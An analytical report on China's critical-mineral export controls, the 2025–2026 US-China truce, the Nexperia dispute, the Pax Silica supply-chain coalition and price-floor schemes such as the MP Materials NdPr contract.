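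Prices don't help much in measuring the shortage. S&P Global reports that neodymium-praseodymium oxide was priced at $120 a kilogram in North America at the end of April 2026, $5 less than a month earlier, but neodymium wasn't on the April 2025 list.

The rare-earth controls coincided with American concessions. In early July 2025, for example, the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China that it had imposed weeks earlier. The controls had stopped production lines, which probably contributed to the concessions, but the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and much else at the time, so it's impossible to say how much.

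China went much further on 9 October 2025, with six announcements covering five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), processing equipment, battery materials, synthetic diamonds and technical know-how. One also restricted Chinese citizens and companies from helping with rare-earth or magnet production abroad, which would have made it harder for other countries to build an alternative supply.

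The licensing system is a source of information as well as a barrier. Pillsbury notes that applications under the technology rules must describe the technology and its end use in significant detail. A government that reads thousands of these applications learns which foreign companies depend on which materials, even if it approves every one. This is a modest version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

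### Rules that follow goods abroad

Announcement No. 61, one of the October measures, was China's first attempt to apply a rule of this kind to goods outside its territory. It would require a Chinese licence to export goods from one foreign country to another if they are controlled rare-earth items from China, contain Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. A $1,000 component containing $1 worth of the listed materials would fall under the rule.

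The United States has had similar rules for longer. Its *de minimis* rule covers foreign goods with more than a certain share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent. China needs a far lower threshold because rare earths make up so little of a finished product's cost that a 25 per cent threshold would exclude almost every product.

The American foreign-direct-product rule applies to products based on the technology used to make them, rather than their American content. A chip made abroad by a foreign company can fall under American export law if its maker used specified American software or technology, or equipment derived from them. Practically every advanced chip plant uses some of these. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, although TSMC is Taiwanese and made Huawei's advanced chips in Asia. This is weaponised interdependence in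 the strict sense, since the United States controlled a hub without doing the manufacturing, a form of power that chipmakers' market shares would not reveal.

The same legal reach supports today's licensing of AI chips. In November 2026, the United States extended that licensing to computing rented remotely from data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

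Another American measure, the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, widened the reach of the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive certain goods without a licence. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* explains that the rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, so a listed Chinese company could no longer avoid them by buying through a subsidiary. The rule applied worldwide, but lawyers expected it to affect China most. China made its October announcements ten days after the rule.

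### The truce

President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Within weeks the two governments made a deal. In the main exchange, which China's commerce ministry described openly, the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China would suspend its October controls for the same period. China separately suspended the second article of Announcement No. 46, which covers gallium and germanium.

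This is the clearest case in which mineral controls changed American conduct, because the United States set aside a specific rule in return. It did so before most of the October controls had taken effect. But the tariff threat was putting pressure on China at the same time, so each government could reasonably believe that its own leverage had forced the other to give way.

In November 2026 the governments extended the arrangement for a short time. China's pause on the October controls now runs until 10 January 2027, AsiaOne reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end of the American suspension to the same day. China also added two months to its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S.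 entities* (2026).

Several controls never lapsed:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | in force |
| China: ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | in force |
| China: near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US (December 2024) | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China: licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items (February 2025) | in force |
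| China: licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | in force |
| China: ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations (April 2025) | suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China: expanded rare-earth, battery and diamond controls (October 2025) | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US: Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The controls that stopped car factories are still in place. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, but the Chinese announcements that Pillsbury reviewed did not mention any. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, the White House announced that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, though China's summary did not mention rare earths. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services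 Institute, a British defence think tank, told S&P Global that the wording suggested China would keep its licensing system.

Chinese officials stress national security and stability in their explanations. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi describes the latest extension as a sign of goodwill and says that clear signals let companies prepare for changes in supply. But the truce does not protect America's allies. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who was using its dual-use exports and for what.

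### Nexperia and leverage on both sides

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. These are cheap and very different from AI chips, but cars need hundreds of them. Wingtech had been on the US Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025, the day after the United States issued that rule, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Nexperia's Dutch management later stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. In November, China allowed exports for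 civilian use to resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

Each side controlled a step that the other could not quickly replace, so neither could win by holding out. The cost-share argument fits well here because a carmaker would have paid ten times the usual price for a diode, but it needed time to test and approve a different one.

The dispute between Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, continued in November 2026, when Nexperia sued Wingtech, its founder and two Chinese Nexperia companies for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a separate, competing supply chain in China. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Wingtech disputes both the allegations and the damages. Later that month an Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges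 as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The officials the court had appointed to oversee Nexperia then began looking for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that they deny planning to split the company, although Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese business.

### Does using leverage destroy it?

A supplier that cuts off its customers gives them a reason to find other suppliers. On this view, a government can use its leverage only a few times, and a wise government would hardly ever use it.

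*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this argument. It defines a hegemon's power over a buyer as the gap between what the buyer earns with access to the hegemon's inputs and what it would earn without them. Other governments expect pressure, so they narrow this gap by subsidising alternatives at home or restricting the use of the hegemon's goods. A hegemon can therefore end up with more power if it first commits to limits on coercion, because other countries then feel safer depending on it.

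They also find that power grows disproportionately as a supplier approaches complete control. A simplified version of their assumptions shows why. Suppose buyers can switch between suppliers with a constant elasticity of substitution ε, which measures how readily they replace one supplier's product with another's. If they lose a supplier with a share s of their spending, the cost of that type of input is multiplied by

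(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

With ε set at 5 for illustration, losing a supplier with a 95 per cent share raises the cost by 111 per cent. With an 85 per cent share the increase is 61 per cent, and with 75 per cent it is 41 per cent. The first ten points of diversification therefore reduce the increase by 50 percentage points, and the next ten by only 20. For a supplier with a 99 per cent share, like China in gallium, diversifying by ten points would cut the increase from 216 to 74 per cent. Even a modest second source may therefore be worth a lot, although the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their usual prices, which small gallium producers could not do quickly.

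If the objection is right, China's controls should have produced such second sources. There was little sign of them in gallium by 2025. Akimitsu's index of production concentration by country rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, two years after licensing began, as the last production outside China ended. Rare-earth mining also became more concentrated over those five years, and its index rose from 3,768 to 5,054. Rare-earth processing became slightly less concentrated after 2023, but China still does about 90 per cent of it, fifteen years after a dispute with Japan first alarmed buyers.

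Buyers have mostly responded by using less rare-earth material per unit, nearly 30 per cent less than in 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. Akimitsu thinks companies are much more willing to use less of a material within a technology than to abandon the technology. Using less makes stocks last longer but does not end the supplier's dominance.

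In Nexperia's case, by contrast, a rival supply chain appeared within about a year, if the company's allegations are true. Diodes are much easier to make than separated rare earths, and the Chinese side already had the packaging plants. The objection seems strongest for products that buyers can replace quickly, where a supplier had only brief leverage anyway. For refined minerals, a supplier may be able to use its leverage repeatedly for a decade or more without losing it.

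The truce could prolong it further. A company deciding whether to build a refinery outside China has to guess whether the controls will return, which would help it sell its output, or cheap Chinese supply will continue and undercut it. Suspending the controls for two months at a time doesn't make that guess easier. The suspensions also fall well short of the binding restraint that Clayton and colleagues recommend to hegemons, since both governments have kept the suspended rules ready for use.

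Governments facing coercion can also overreact. In the simplest version of the fragmentation model, which concerns financial services, every country protects itself by relying entirely on its own system. Each ignores the economies of scale that the others lose, and all end up worse off than if there were neither coercion nor defences against it. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security at far lower cost by diversifying only the inputs that a hegemon almost completely controls.

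## What a supply-chain coalition is and what Pax Silica commits its members to

A second source of a scarce material helps every country that buys the material, including those that did not help fund the source. Suppose a gallium refinery outside China needs a subsidy of $60 million, and three countries would each gain security worth $30 million from it. If they share the subsidy equally, each pays $20 million and has a net gain of $10 million. If one refuses but can still buy the gallium, the other two must pay $30 million each and only break even. All three have a reason to wait for the others, so they may never build the refinery, even though it is worth more to them than the subsidy.

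A supply-chain coalition can overcome this problem if its members make binding commitments to pay, or if they reserve the output for those who pay. A looser agreement may still be useful, for instance by connecting investors with mining projects, but it lets each member leave the others to pay.

### Five forms of coalition

Coalitions differ mainly in what a government gives up by joining.

| Form | What members do | What a member gives up | Example |
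|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | state common aims and promise to cooperate | very little | Pax Silica Declaration (2025) |
| Investment club | put public money into agreed projects | loans, guarantees or equity | Quad minerals framework (2026) |
| Joint purchasing group | combine their orders | some freedom to buy alone | European gas buyers (from 2023) |
| Trade bloc with common rules | apply the same tariffs, standards or minimum prices to outsiders | part of its trade policy | minerals agreement proposed by the US |
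| Export-control group | withhold the same goods from outsiders | export sales | US, Dutch and Japanese limits on chip technology |

An export-control group gives its members leverage over outsiders, whereas the other forms of coalition protect members from a supplier's leverage. The United States coordinated its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). It needed their cooperation because a Chinese plant that couldn't buy an American etching machine might otherwise have bought one from Japan's Tokyo Electron.

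A coalition's form does not determine whether its members have legal obligations. *Mapping U.S. Critical Mineral International Agreements* (Rooper, 2026), a Climate Leadership Council guide, describes the Quad framework between the United States, Japan, Australia and India as non-binding, although its members hope to mobilise up to $20 billion in public and private support. The American action plans with Mexico, Japan and the European Union are also non-binding, but they are meant to prepare a binding trade agreement under which members would enforce minimum prices at their borders.

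### How often minerals agreements bind anyone

Governments have signed many minerals agreements in a short time. Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026), in *Critical minerals agreements*, mapped 114 of them from 2021 to 2026 for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London. They read 29 closely to see what each provides on investment, local processing, revenue, skills, social and environmental protection, and offtake (contracts to buy a producer's future output). They warn that the agreements may put large economies' security of supply ahead of the development of the countries that mine the minerals.

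Half of the deals are secret, according to IIED's *Scramble for critical minerals sees uneven protections for nature and human rights*. *Mapping the Green Transition in Recent Economic Agreements*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, covers a broader set of 71 economic agreements from January 2025 to June 2026, and 46 of them have public texts. If a text is secret, outsiders can't check whether it contains obligations, let alone whether the parties meet them.

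Any figure for the binding share is therefore approximate. Godoy (2026), in *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth*, reports that more than 60 per cent of the agreements signed up to May 2026 were non-binding. Godoy, an analyst at the mining consultancy Plusmining, counts just over 70 agreements and policy frameworks since 2021, so the percentage can't be applied directly to IIED's 114. The United States had signed more than 20 agreements in 18 months, only a handful of them binding.

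Experts can disagree about whether an agreement is binding. Godoy calls the American agreement with the Democratic Republic of the Congo binding, while Rooper includes it in a survey of non-binding agreements. They may disagree because this agreement mixes specific promises with general ones. For example, Congo commits to amending its mining laws, whereas the United States mostly promises to give Congolese projects priority for finance.

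Governments have practical reasons to avoid binding agreements. A memorandum of understanding needs no ratification, so ministers can sign it within weeks. Cotula (2026) objects in *Producer countries and critical minerals diplomacy* that skipping ratification also lets ministers bypass the parliamentary and public oversight a treaty might receive. The next government can drop a memorandum just as easily, which matters a great deal to a company planning a refinery that will take years to pay for itself.

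The United States obtains binding promises when it has something valuable to withhold. Public Citizen's *The Trump Administration's Many Tools for Seizing Critical Minerals Abroad* describes a series of enforceable trade agreements, some with minerals provisions, that countries negotiated to reduce the tariffs President Trump had imposed on them. Pax Silica offers its members no reward comparable to that tariff relief.

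### What producer countries receive

The Congo agreement of December 2025 shows what a large buyer may ask for. In Rooper's summary, American and allied investors get "first-opportunity rights", meaning they can bid for certain mining assets before others. Congo also gives American investors preferential taxes and ten years of stable legal terms. In return, it can expect help with geological surveys and building its own processing plants, and American public lenders will give its projects priority.

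Malaysia and Thailand signed memoranda with similar first-opportunity rights. *The international trade dimensions of the United States critical minerals security strategy* (Usman 2026) finds that American minerals deals repeatedly combine an emphasis on domestic processing with ways to exclude third parties, and concludes that the pattern is deliberate. Local processing could help a producer country keep more of the value of its ore. But excluding Chinese bidders reduces competition for its mines and probably lowers the price it can get for them.

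Congo also has minerals agreements with China and the EU, so it is not tied to one side. But Cotula, Okenda and colleagues (2026), in *Critical minerals diplomacy and the DRC*, argue that unequal power limits what a country like Congo can achieve against large economies. They recommend a clearer national strategy, more openness and closer coordination with other mineral-rich countries.

Producer countries have some bargaining power. Indonesia used its nickel deposits to promote refining at home, Congo restricted cobalt exports when prices were low, and Zambia reportedly rejected conditions that the United States had proposed. But most producer countries still negotiate alone, while buyers can coordinate in several forums. Cotula reports calls for producer countries to negotiate as a group, which would be a supply-chain coalition of producers.

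### The Pax Silica Declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* of 12 December 2025 is about 500 words long. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The closest they come to a promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration provides for no budget, secretariat, voting rule, deadline or procedure for settling disputes. It also doesn't commit members to share supplies in a shortage, as members of the International Energy Agency have been committed to do with oil since the 1970s.

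The Declaration lists eight areas for cooperation:

- software applications and platforms
- frontier foundation models
- connectivity and network infrastructure
- compute and semiconductors
- advanced manufacturing
- transport logistics
- minerals refining and processing
- energy

The list is not exhaustive, but it includes refining and leaves out mining, which is significant because refining is usually more concentrated. It also includes frontier models, which takes Pax Silica well beyond earlier minerals schemes. The Atlantic Council sees this breadth as one of Pax Silica's main innovations, because previous American initiatives dealt with each layer separately, so a country could be a favoured partner in one and a second-class partner in another.

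The signatories don't name China, but they express concern about "overcapacity" and "unfair dumping practices", meaning that factories produce more than the market can absorb and sell the surplus abroad at very low prices. They also want to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own export laws. Pax Silica has no common list of controlled goods, so it is not yet an export-control group.

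The signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" but do not say when a dependency becomes excessive. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act sets a benchmark that, by 2030, no single outside country should supply more than 65 per cent of the EU's consumption of any strategic raw material at any stage of processing. Under the Pax Silica text, a member could replace a Chinese supplier with a single American one and fairly claim to have done what it signed up to, because the text encourages links with "reliable partners".

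American officials openly want other countries to rely on American technology. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described three races in AI: for innovation, market share and secure supply chains. Winning the race for market share, he said, means making American-led systems "the global default". A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) treats Pax Silica as part of an effort to spread the American technology stack and contain Chinese-made alternatives.

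Some versions of the text make the American role more explicit. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph, missing from the copy on the Lithuanian government's website, that recalls President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. Members' obligations would be the same under both versions.

### Who has signed

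Seven countries signed in December 2025, and the number more than tripled by the following summer.

| Date | New signatories | Countries in total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
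| May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington think tank, also lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Italy appears to have been the latest to sign as of late November. Counts of 26 or 27 usually add the EU, which signed in its own right in June, and the Netherlands, which appears on some membership lists but has not signed.

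The early members each had something specific to contribute. The Atlantic Council mentions Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, Australian minerals, Indian engineers, and energy and capital from the Gulf. The ten countries that joined in June are a more mixed group, although Chile is a major copper producer and Panama's canal carries much of the world's cargo.

Countries also had their own reasons to join. In India's case, Carnegie emphasises AI more than minerals. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the second tier of its AI Diffusion Rule, a system for rationing exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Pax Silica offered India the status of a trusted partner instead, and India signed during its own AI summit. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU hopes for stronger supply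 chains and opportunities for European companies, and joining will contribute to its "tech sovereignty". That last aim is in some tension with Helberg's hope that American-led systems will become the default.

The two most important chokepoints in chipmaking are in places that have not signed. Taiwan, home of TSMC, took part in the first summit and is a "nonsignatory partner", as is the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines. Almost no members have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which may explain its status. The Dutch government faces no such diplomatic obstacle and stayed out despite repeated American invitations, the Atlantic Council reports. The EU's signature changes little here because the Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines.

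Canada attended the early discussions as an observer but has not signed the declaration. It belongs to FORGE, an American-led minerals forum, so it still cooperates with most of the same governments on mining and refining. Members differ little from close partners because the declaration is non-binding and both can join projects.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which concerns how governments should treat AI. It is separate from the December text on supply chains, though the two are easy to confuse because the same American officials promoted both. ITIF summarises the statement's aims as wider access to AI, faster development and use, and better digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes a commitment to pro-growth policies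 over strict regulation.

Helberg told the summit that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. But that same month the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic, an American developer, disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals. Asked about this, a State Department representative said that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible. That may be true, but "trusted partner" status guarantees little, since citizens of countries that had signed Pax Silica also lost access.

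### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are the ten countries that had joined Pax Silica by February 2026, and Helberg gathered them at what he called a Founders Retreat. Neither the EU nor any of the fifteen later members signed. On 24 November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted ten signatories.

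Pax Silica may therefore be dividing into an inner group and a wider circle. This could make it more effective, since ten governments can agree more easily than 25. It would also leave Germany, with its large industrial economy, and Chile, with its copper, outside the group that plans the detailed work.

The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The original initiative lacked such groups. In July, Rooper compared American minerals agreements against nine recommended features and found that Pax Silica had investment and trade coordination but no working group, stockpiling or price support.

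The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration addresses economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, again without naming China. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It also does not specify how the groups will work, how much money they will have or how outsiders will judge the results.

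The group on technology security deserves the most attention because it could turn Pax Silica into an export-control group without a negotiated treaty. This would happen if its members agreed on a common list of goods and customers. If they only exchange information about smuggling, each will keep its own export policy.

### Money announced and money spent

US government funding passes through several stages: a department announces an intention, Congress appropriates funds, the department obligates them by signing a grant or contract, and the Treasury pays. Reports about Pax Silica often mention a sum without specifying which stage it has reached.

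On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and that it would work with Congress to allocate the money. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be small for this industry, since a single advanced chip plant costs well over $10 billion.

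The fund makes more sense as a way to attract other investors. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* names Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as proposed investors, and says the consortium needs a few early successes. An investor may commit money to a consortium and later find no project worth funding.

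Helberg announced the Panama project, Pax Pass, at the June summit as a faster route through Panama for AI supply-chain goods from member countries. On 12 August the State Department invited applications to build the system, which would check shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate each one's risk, and speed up approved cargo. Applications closed eight days later. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing showed the programme's estimated total funding as zero.

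That zero may be a clerical matter, and Bureaucracy Times does not treat it as proof that no money exists. But by 17 November it had been unable to confirm a recipient, a signed award or any operations. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request is in an explanatory statement for the 2027 budget, and that statement is not law.

The system could matter more for controlling trade than for speeding it up. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, so its operators could see who was sending AI hardware to whom. Bean, who supports the project, expects that such data could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. Later phases would extend the system to India, parts of Latin America, and Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica. A company without trusted status might wait longer at the port.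 It is still unclear how such a company could challenge the decision or correct an error. National customs authorities would keep the legal power to admit or refuse cargo.

Other projects are at an early stage. They include a training programme with Stanford University and a planned industrial zone of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines. The zone's terms have caused a dispute.

### Criticisms and replies

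Bean, of the think tank ORF America, lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out countries such as Canada and Mexico. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute made the first criticism in January 2026, noting that the declaration still had no implementation mechanism. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) quoted Elcano approvingly ten months later, although by then the San Francisco signatories had at least proposed working groups.

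Bean replies that a loose structure is useful. Pax Silica's members sign a general declaration and then make individual agreements with the United States, which can draw on each country's strengths. Godoy also sees some value in non-binding agreements, because mining projects take decades and governments want room to adapt. The speed of Pax Silica's growth supports them, since a treaty that 25 parliaments had to ratify could hardly have gained 18 members in under eight months.

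But fast growth is weak evidence of success when joining requires so little. Companies need customers, finance and predictable rules before they build a refinery, and a declaration provides none of these. Bean largely accepts this, and suggested that Pax Silica should have concrete results by its first anniversary in December 2026, such as investments, offtake agreements, construction or money from Congress. The November declaration produced working groups, which Bean did not include among those results.

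The Atlantic Council's main objection is that Pax Silica has too few mineral producers. It argued in early 2026 that Australia and India could not meet the coalition's needs alone, and that memoranda with producers would not help if companies continued to process the ore elsewhere. It proposed a fund to build refineries in the producing countries. Since then, Argentina, Chile, Kazakhstan and the Philippines have joined, which answers part of the objection. Congo, Indonesia and Brazil have not joined, and Pax Silica has no African member, although Africa has more than 60 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves.

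These absences could hurt the coalition because producers increasingly want to do the refining themselves. They may prefer whoever offers to build a plant in their country if Pax Silica's members plan refineries without them, and Chinese companies have long done this in Indonesia. For most of the minerals concerned, though, refining is a more urgent problem than mining, and a coalition of refiners and chipmakers could buy ore from countries that never join. The United States also has separate agreements with producers, including Congo.

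The complaint about American dominance is harder to answer. Members can expect help in buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council found that foreign companies apparently cannot join the consortia that sell them under the American AI export programme. Partner countries' companies would then be customers for the full technology package, not suppliers. The White House announced an initiative in February 2026 to include partner countries' firms, but the Commerce Department's guidance a month later did not mention it.

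### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government objects to Pax Silica as an exclusive bloc. According to Science and Technology Daily, its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and saying that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groups. The newspaper adds that separating China from global supply chains would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. Both points have some merit, but China's export licensing, which stopped production at foreign car factories in 2025, is one of the main reasons other governments want such a coalition.

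Premier Li Qiang also proposed a Chinese-led organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits more widely, particularly with developing countries.

The organisation is more a diplomatic counterpart to Pax Silica than a functional one. China designed it for cooperation on AI and its governance, not to secure minerals or chips, so it isn't a supply-chain coalition in the sense used here. The two overlap mainly where Pax Silica's members deal with AI policy, as in the AI Opportunity Statement, and where both sides offer other countries access to technology.

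Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both. The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid this, and both countries have reasons for it. Singapore trades heavily with China and the United States, and Kazakhstan has a long border with China and minerals that both powers want. Science and Technology Daily cites an American think tank's finding that many middle powers are "joining everything" rather than choosing sides on AI rules. Dual membership would become difficult if the San Francisco working groups agreed to withhold particular technologies from China, and Singapore would be affected first because it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

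## Diversifying critical minerals: price floors, purchase guarantees and stockpiles

Pax Silica's members have promised to cooperate on refining, but companies decide whether to build refineries based on costs, prices and customers. Diversification means adding independent suppliers at a given step of the supply chain. For most critical minerals, refining is the step that matters, and private companies outside China have rarely invested in it, even where ore was easy to get.

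### Why private companies rarely build rival refineries

A new refinery usually has higher costs than its established competitors. The IEA's *Policy pathways* (2026) estimates that refining projects outside the leading producing countries cost 20 to over 150 per cent more to build, and 50 per cent more to run. These projects are smaller, and few companies outside the dominant country make the specialised machinery. Once a refinery is running, engineers may still need a long time to make a product pure enough for a battery or chip company to certify.

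A new refinery could still make a profit with higher costs than its competitors. Suppose an established refinery spends $40 to process a kilogram of metal and a newcomer spends $60. At a market price of $80, the newcomer earns $20 a kilogram towards the cost of its plant. If the price falls to $50, the established refinery still covers its running costs, but the newcomer loses $10 a kilogram and eventually closes, after which the price can recover. A bank that foresees this may refuse to lend to the newcomer even while the price is $80. In that case, the established refinery never has to cut its price.

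Reuters' *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (2026) describes low prices as a tactic that China has used repeatedly, by letting its producers operate at a loss. Intent is hard to establish, though, because ordinary overcapacity has the same effect. Argus' *Low gallium demand balances production cuts* (2019) reports that Chinese gallium sold for 960 to 1,010 yuan a kilogram in the second quarter of 2019, when it cost about 1,000 yuan to produce. Few foreign producers were left to drive out by then, and one large Chinese producer had to halve its output. Prices this low can ruin an investor elsewhere whether or not they are deliberate.

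Cheap Chinese gallium ended production in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany between 2013 and 2016. The German plant, Ingal Stade, closed around the time the European price reached a record low of $110 to $130 a kilogram in August 2016, according to Fastmarkets. By 2025 American importers were paying an estimated average of $580 (USGS 2026), and SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* puts European spot trades at $2,350, though for a purer grade. The plant would have been very valuable by then, but to keep it open its owners would have had to risk nine years of losses without knowing whether the price would recover.

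For gallium, price risk is a bigger obstacle than construction. Industry sources told Fastmarkets that a new plant would take only 12 to 18 months to bring online, but experts told it that investors would need some form of price support because of the same volatility that contributed to the German closure.

A refinery also needs ore and customers at the same time. MP Materials owns Mountain Pass in California, the only large rare-earth mine in North America, but until July 2025 it sold concentrate (partly processed ore) to China, where most of the refiners were. A refiner outside China may find that mines have already promised their ore to Chinese buyers, and its potential customers want to test samples before they sign a contract. A sensible plan for a mine, a refinery or a magnet factory can therefore fail because the other two don't exist yet.

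### How a price floor works

A price floor is a guaranteed minimum price that protects a new producer from being undercut. The best-known example is in MP Materials' July 2025 deal with the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War). The floor covers neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the mixture of rare earths used in most strong permanent magnets. It is set at $110 a kilogram from 1 October 2025 to 31 December 2035, according to the company's quarterly report (MP Materials, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists notes that this was nearly double the market price when the deal was signed.

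The arrangement is a contract for difference, as the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* explains. MP Materials sells its product at whatever price it can get, and every quarter the government pays:

($110 − benchmark price) × kilograms covered

The benchmark comes from a published price index, so MP Materials can't increase the payment by selling cheaply, and it keeps the gain if it negotiates a better price. If the benchmark rises above $110, the government pays nothing. Once the company's planned second magnet plant in Texas, 10X, reaches full capacity, MP Materials will have to pay the government 30 per cent of any excess over $110.

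For a quarter in which the agreement covers 1,000 tonnes, or a million kilograms, the payments would be:

| Benchmark price per kg | Before 10X reaches full capacity | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | government pays $40 million | government pays $40 million |
| $100 | government pays $10 million | government pays $10 million |
| $130 | no payment | company pays $6 million |

The first payment, for the last quarter of 2025, was $51 million, according to MarketBeat. The next was $42.3 million, in a quarter when MP Materials sold 1,006 tonnes. That is about $42 per kilogram sold, which would imply a benchmark of $68 if the payment covered only those sales. The agreement also covers material that the company stockpiles, so the benchmark may have been higher.

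Payments have fallen since then because the market price has risen. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the last quarter of 2026 at around $100 a kilogram and to receive about $8 a kilogram from the government. The government's payment would total about $8 million, less than a sixth of the payment a year earlier.

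The cost of the price floor over ten years is uncertain. In *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience*, Deese, Khan and Reese (2026) simulated a thousand price paths under each of three assumptions about long-run price growth. They estimate that the floor's cost has a present value of $2.1 billion if long-run prices don't grow and $1.1 billion if they grow by 10 per cent a year, with a best estimate of $1.5 billion. The whole deal, which also includes a cheap loan, government shares in the company and a guarantee for the magnet plant, costs between $0.9 billion and $2.7 billion, or roughly 15 to 45 per cent of the value of the NdPr and magnets that MP Materials would produce.

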